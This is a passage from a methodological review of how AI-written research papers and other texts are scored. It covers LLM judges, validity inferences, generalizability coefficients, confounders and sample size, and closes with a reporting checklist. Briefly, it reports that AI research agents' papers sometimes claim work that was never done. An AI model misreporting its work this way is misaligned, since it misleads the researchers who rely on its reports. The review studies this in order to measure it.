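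The evidence for the first half of this conclusion is good but incomplete. The test starts from the scientists' criticisms, so it shows whether the judge finds the faults that experts find, but not how often it marks as faults things an expert would accept. A judge that failed every item would do well on it. The scientists also saw no papers by GPT-6-Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, two of the three best agents, whose remaining faults may be harder to detect.

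### Would human papers pass?

One objection to such a strict test is that many human papers would fail it too, since errors are common in published work. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a study that used software to recalculate about 250,000 p-values in psychology papers and found at least one inconsistency in roughly half of the papers. *Do Papers Tell the Whole Story?* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites another study, in which only 13.3% of software-engineering papers were free of problems that affect reproducibility.

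Mismatches between paper and code also have innocent causes. Xu and colleagues' case studies of bioinformatics software suggest that the most common is that authors consider a detail unimportant. *SciCoQA* (2026) adds that one person may write the code and another the paper, or someone may update the code without changing the manuscript.

There is no human baseline to settle the matter, because nobody has yet pursued the 15 directions and written follow-ups to grade. The studies of published papers can't serve as one, because they count different faults and the people who wrote those papers, unlike the agents, had not seen a list of conditions beforehand.

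The objection is strongest for completeness. The judge found required files or records missing or inadequate in 128 of the 135 submissions, and many good scientists would also fail to keep every record on such a list. The objection is weaker for integrity. Claiming to have done work that was never done is a serious fault in anyone's paper, and the standard can be met, since GPT-6-Astra passed every integrity item on 11 of 15 papers.

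Researchers could get a partial baseline by applying the general integrity items to the 15 original papers, wherever the code and logs still exist. They could get a better one by having scientists carry out some of the follow-ups under the same rules, though that could take months per paper. Ordinary peer review won't supply these figures. *Position* (2026), which argues for making results easier to verify, describes having reviewers compare code with papers as unrealistic because of the work and computing required. It predicts that automated systems will do the first round of checks.

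## What a score says about the model that wrote the text

Readers of an evaluation usually want to know about the model, but the texts scored are only a sample of what it can write. Ren and Wang, for instance, scored six proposals and describe their metrics as a way to assess the "writing capabilities" of LLMs. Drawing conclusions about those capabilities from six proposals requires several inferences, each of which can be wrong independently of the others.

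### From one text to a general ability

The measurement theorist Michael Kane treats validity as a property of a claim, not of a test. An evaluator states the claim, sets out the inferences that lead from the score to the claim, and looks for evidence for each. *Validation of educational assessments* describes four inferences: from a performance to a score, from the score to performance on the whole test, from the test to real life, and from there to a decision. *Where Assessment Validation and Responsible AI Meet* (2024) describes a version with six for TOEFL, an English-language exam. One addition is explanation, the inference that an underlying ability accounts for the scores.

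For AI-written text, the chain could look like this:

| Inference | Claim | Evidence it needs | Example of how it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | This abstract deserves a 4 | Independent experts give similar scores for the same reasons | The grader rewards length |
| Generalisation | The model's abstracts usually deserve about a 4 | Many topics, several drafts and more than one grader | The abstract was the best of ten |
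| Extrapolation | The model would do about as well on surveys and proposals | Scores on surveys and proposals | The model loses the thread in long texts |
| Explanation | The model has a general writing ability | Models that score well on one writing task also do so on others, and the link with unrelated skills is weaker | A good search tool produced the high scores |

The last row lists evidence of convergent and discriminant validity, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats as the core of any claim about a model's abilities.

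An editor deciding about one abstract needs only the first inference, but a claim about writing ability needs all four, and strong evidence for one doesn't make up for weak evidence for another. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments* therefore recommends testing the most questionable assumptions first. Evaluators of AI text put most of their effort into scoring and often give extrapolation little attention. Of the 445 language-model benchmarks reviewed in *Measuring what Matters*, fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and only 31% included a comparison with a more realistic setting.

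Two sound studies may also not support a conclusion that combines their results. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, warns that a shared label can hide a change in what researchers are measuring. Suppose one study shows that an LLM judge agrees with experts about the quality of abstracts, and another uses the same judge to rank models on literature surveys. Both concern "writing quality", but the first study gives little support to the ranking in the second, because a survey can fail in ways that an abstract can't.

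### Measuring too little or too much

A score can misrepresent what it is meant to measure in two ways. It can miss part of it, as SurGE's Content Quality Score does by leaving out contradictions between sections. It can also vary with something it isn't meant to measure, such as length or a familiar style. Psychologists call the first problem *construct underrepresentation* and the second *construct-irrelevant variance*.

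Researchers can test for both by changing a text. The score should fall if they damage a quality it is supposed to cover, for instance by swapping two results in an abstract, and stay the same if they change something that shouldn't matter, such as the layout.

Whether a failure is relevant depends on the claim about the model. In tests of an early version of the AI Scientist, GPT-4o often failed to finish a paper because it made mistakes in LaTeX, the typesetting language. Those mistakes are relevant to a claim about its ability to produce papers, but not to a claim about its prose. *Measuring what Matters* recommends testing such side skills separately and allowing retries, so that formatting errors aren't mistaken for a lack of the ability being tested.

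### What else moves the score

Many things besides the model can raise or lower a score:

| Influence | How it can change the score | How a study can control it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | One wording may suit one model better | Give every model the same set of differently worded prompts |
| Supplied references | They provide content and real citations | Test each topic with and without them, and change nothing else |
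| Tools and agent software | Search and automatic error correction improve the text | Run all the models in the same software, and repeat the test in another |
| Number of drafts | The best of ten beats a typical draft | Fix the number in advance and score every draft |
| Human selection | People remove the weak texts | Score a random sample, or report how many texts people discarded |
| Topic | Some topics are easier or better known | Use the same topics for every model, drawn at random from a defined set |
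| Length | Graders may reward longer texts | Set a word limit, or compare texts of similar length |
| Training data | The model may have memorised the published text it has to match | Use papers that appeared after the model's training data ended |

In Ren and Wang's comparison, when the researchers supplied papers, they also followed separate guidelines for writing with AI, so a difference in scores could come from the papers or from the guidelines.

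Software that suits some models better than others can make a comparison unfair, even when every model runs in it. In one of the AI Scientist tests, each of four models started from 51 ideas. Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned 37 of them into finished papers, DeepSeek Coder 28, Llama 3.1 405B 20 and GPT-4o 16. DeepSeek Coder often produced output that the coding tool couldn't read. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* gives average scores for the finished papers only, and GPT-4o's average (2.81) is higher than DeepSeek's (2.61). If every missing paper counted as a 1, the lowest possible score, GPT-4o would average 1.57 and DeepSeek 1.88.

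Developers can select heavily from a model's output before they submit a paper for review. The AI Scientist's developers chose one of the three papers they sent to the ICLR workshop from 25 ideas, eight experiments and 24 write-ups.

Not every influence matters in every study. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) measured several of them for a safety benchmark. The choice of LLM judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the result, and the wording of the prompt accounted for less than 0.5%. Messing recommends a small pilot study to identify the large influences before spending money on the main study.

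### Topics, graders and repeated runs

Holding an influence on scores constant makes a comparison fairer, but the result then applies only to that one setting. To generalise, a study has to vary the setting and measure how much the scores change. *Generalizability theory*, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, provides the mathematics for this by splitting the single error term of classical test theory by source.

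Suppose several models write on several topics, and several graders score every text. Some topics are harder than others and some graders stricter, but neither affects the ranking of the models, since every model faces the same topics and graders. The ranking suffers when a model does unusually well on a particular topic, or when a grader particularly likes a certain model. The generalizability coefficient, which works like a reliability, is:

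G = M / (M + MT/t + MG/g + E/(t × g))

M is the variance between models, MT is the variance from models doing better on some topics than on others, and MG is the variance from graders favouring particular models. E is the remaining variance, including random variation between runs, and t and g are the numbers of topics and graders. The effect of MT shrinks only with more topics, and that of MG only with more graders.

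Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, applied this to a Chinese exam, with students in place of models. Thirty college students each wrote two stories and two emails. Two trained examiners and seven LLMs scored all 120 texts from 0 to 6. For the emails and the human graders, the variances were 0.504 between students, 0.297 for students and topics, 0.054 for students and graders, and 0.088 left over. Putting these into the formula gives:

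| | 1 grader | 2 graders | 4 graders | Unlimited graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 topic | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| 2 topics | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| 4 topics | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.87 |

Scores from two topics and one grader are more reliable (0.67) than scores from one topic and any number of graders (0.63 at most). With four gradings per student, reliability is 0.77 when one grader reads four emails and 0.60 when four graders read the same email. Starting from one topic and one grader, adding either a second topic or a second grader halves the leftover variance, so the second topic helps more whenever MT is larger than MG.

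Agreement between graders on one piece of writing doesn't show how well the writer would do on other topics. The correlation between the two examiners on the same email topic was about 0.85, but this shows only that they agreed about those particular emails. When Song and colleagues also measured how well one email predicts a student's performance on other topics, the figure fell to 0.535. For the LLM graders, it fell from 0.651 to 0.289.

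Human graders were more reliable overall. With two stories, two emails and two graders, the coefficient was 0.81 for people and 0.71 for LLMs. The comparison puts the LLMs at a disadvantage, because the two human examiners had the same training, while the seven models ranged from GPT-3.5 to OpenAI's o1 and are all now old. Replacing one of three LLM graders with a person improved reliability. For emails, though, adding a second LLM to a panel of one person and one LLM lowered it, because the LLMs then had two-thirds of the weight.

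Graders can limit how reliably a test compares AI systems. In *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026), nine LLM judges scored 42 systems' answers to general chatbot questions. With a single judge, G can never exceed M / (M + MG), even with unlimited questions, because the judge's preference for particular systems affects every score. For MT-Bench, a well-known set of questions, this ceiling was 0.60 when estimated from all nine judges and 0.80 when estimated from only the six current ones. Based on all nine, the smallest difference that a test with one judge and 30 questions could reliably detect was 0.58 to 1.24 points on a scale from 0 to 5, depending on the question set. This threshold would probably be lower without the three weak or unusual judges, but the six survey-writing systems in SurGE, which also uses one judge and a scale from 0 to 5, were at most 0.37 points apart.

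Asking the judge to choose between two answers raised the ceiling to 0.99 in Anand's tests, though the answer shown first had an advantage of 8.6 percentage points. Another remedy is to rotate the judges, so that each grades a share of every system's texts. In *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026), five models answered MT-Bench questions and also judged the answers. A single randomly chosen judge disagreed with the whole panel about which model was best 51% of the time. Rotating the judges reduced this to 20% with the same number of gradings. Rotation, like averaging, does not remove a preference that all the judges share.

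Repeating a test can mean having the model write a new text, which measures how much its work varies, or having the judge grade the old text again, which measures only how consistent the judge is. In Anand's first attempt at regrading, 99.8% of the repeat gradings were exact copies because the service that passed requests to the judges had stored their earlier answers. This would have made the judges look almost perfectly consistent.

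### How many texts are enough?

On Ren and Wang's three topics, the content scores of the proposals with supplied papers differ from those of the proposals without them by +5.34, +1.67 and −3.00 points out of 100. The papers therefore seem to help by 1.34 points on average.

The three differences have a standard deviation of 4.18, which divided by √3 gives a standard error of 2.41. With only three values, a 95% confidence interval extends 4.30 standard errors, or 10.4 points, on either side of the mean. Supplying papers could therefore plausibly change the score by anything from about −9 to +12 points, so we can't tell from these data which of the two strategies scores higher.

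If the true gain were 1.34 points and the standard deviation 4.18, a study would need about 80 topics to have an 80% chance of detecting the gain. That number is rough, because three values are too few to estimate the standard deviation reliably. Three topics are also too few to show that the two strategies are equally good. Ren and Wang call their scores "quite similar", which is true of the averages.

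Grading the same texts more often doesn't solve this problem. In *Reliability by Design*, Mikaeili Barouq (2026) had an AI system grade 15 published exam essays ten times each and reports that it matched the official grade in 140 of 150 decisions, or 93.3%. The system gave each essay the same grade every time, so all ten mismatches must come from one essay, and the system really matched the official grade on 14 of 15 essays. The 95% interval for 15 essays is about 70% to 99%, wider than the interval of about 88% to 96% that 150 independent decisions would give.

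Ordinary error bars can also mislead in large studies if they reflect only the number of texts, because they shrink as the study grows while the error from using one judge or one prompt stays the same. In Messing's safety and political examples, the usual standard errors were 53–70% too small. Jiao's *Evaluating Rater Effects of Large Language Models in Automated Essay Scoring* compared ten LLM graders and rightly did not name a best one, because the study was too small.

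### Do newer models write better papers?

*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* reports that the AI Scientist's papers scored higher when it used a more recent model (p < 0.00001). The developers tested 11 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and used the Automated Reviewer to grade all the papers. They conclude that future versions of the system will be substantially more capable.

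Using one grader throughout is a strength, because a grader who is equally lenient towards every paper would not create a trend. The trend is good evidence that newer models, working in this software, wrote papers that this reviewer rated more highly. It also fits other evidence. In *Into the Unknown*, for example, Claude Opus 5.5 passed a higher share of integrity items than Claude Opus 5.

The p-value overstates the evidence. Each model wrote three or six papers, all based on three ideas. If the 11 models were the data points, a p-value that small would require a correlation of about 0.95 between release date and score. A much weaker correlation would be enough if each paper were counted separately, but papers by the same model are not independent evidence about release dates.

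Several other explanations could account for part of the trend:

- **The software.** The results combine two versions of the AI Scientist. One starts from code written by people, while the other writes its own and searches through many experiments. If newer models ran more often in the better version, the software would get mixed up with the date.
- **Other models in the system.** The second version also uses o3 to criticise code and GPT-4o to give feedback, so a paper's score doesn't depend on one model alone.
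- **The reviewer's taste.** The Automated Reviewer's model, o4-mini, may favour text that resembles its own, which would help other models from around 2025.
- **Polish.** Newer models may write smoother or longer papers about research that is no better.
- **Better research.** Newer models may run more successful experiments while writing no better. The papers would then deserve their higher scores, but the trend would say nothing about writing ability.

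The developers could separate the last two by plotting the reviewer's scores for presentation and soundness separately. They could control for the software by running all 11 models in one version, with the same number of experiments and many more ideas. Experts could then grade a sample of papers by old and new models, without knowing which model wrote each one, to check that the trend doesn't depend on o4-mini.

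The trend probably reflects a real improvement in the system's papers, since models got much better at coding and reasoning over this period, but the trend doesn't show how much of the improvement is in the writing.

### What a study should report

Many evaluations leave out what readers need to judge such claims. Only 16% of the benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters* used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Anand examined 628 papers and found that fewer than a quarter state whether the researchers ran their evaluation more than once. At a minimum, a study should report:

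1. The claim that the score is meant to support, and whether it concerns these texts, a whole system or a model's ability.
2. The exact model version, the prompts, the supplied material, the tools and agent software, and any limit on time or computing.
3. How the researchers chose the topics, how many drafts the model wrote, and how many texts failed or were left out by people.
4. The rubric, with its scale, weights and combination rule, and what the graders could see besides the text.
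5. The number and expertise of the graders, or the judge's model version and prompt, and whether the graders knew who had written each text.
6. Agreement for a single grader, calculated from independent scores, with the full distribution of scores.
7. The score and length of every text, along with scores for human-written texts from the same graders.
8. A confidence interval for each main difference, based on the number of topics and not the number of gradings.
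9. Separate results for references and research integrity if the claim depends on them, and whether the model's training data could have included the reference texts.

The individual scores are especially useful because they let readers check the rest. Ren and Wang published every tool's score for every proposal, so anyone can work out that their three differences are too few to rank the two strategies.
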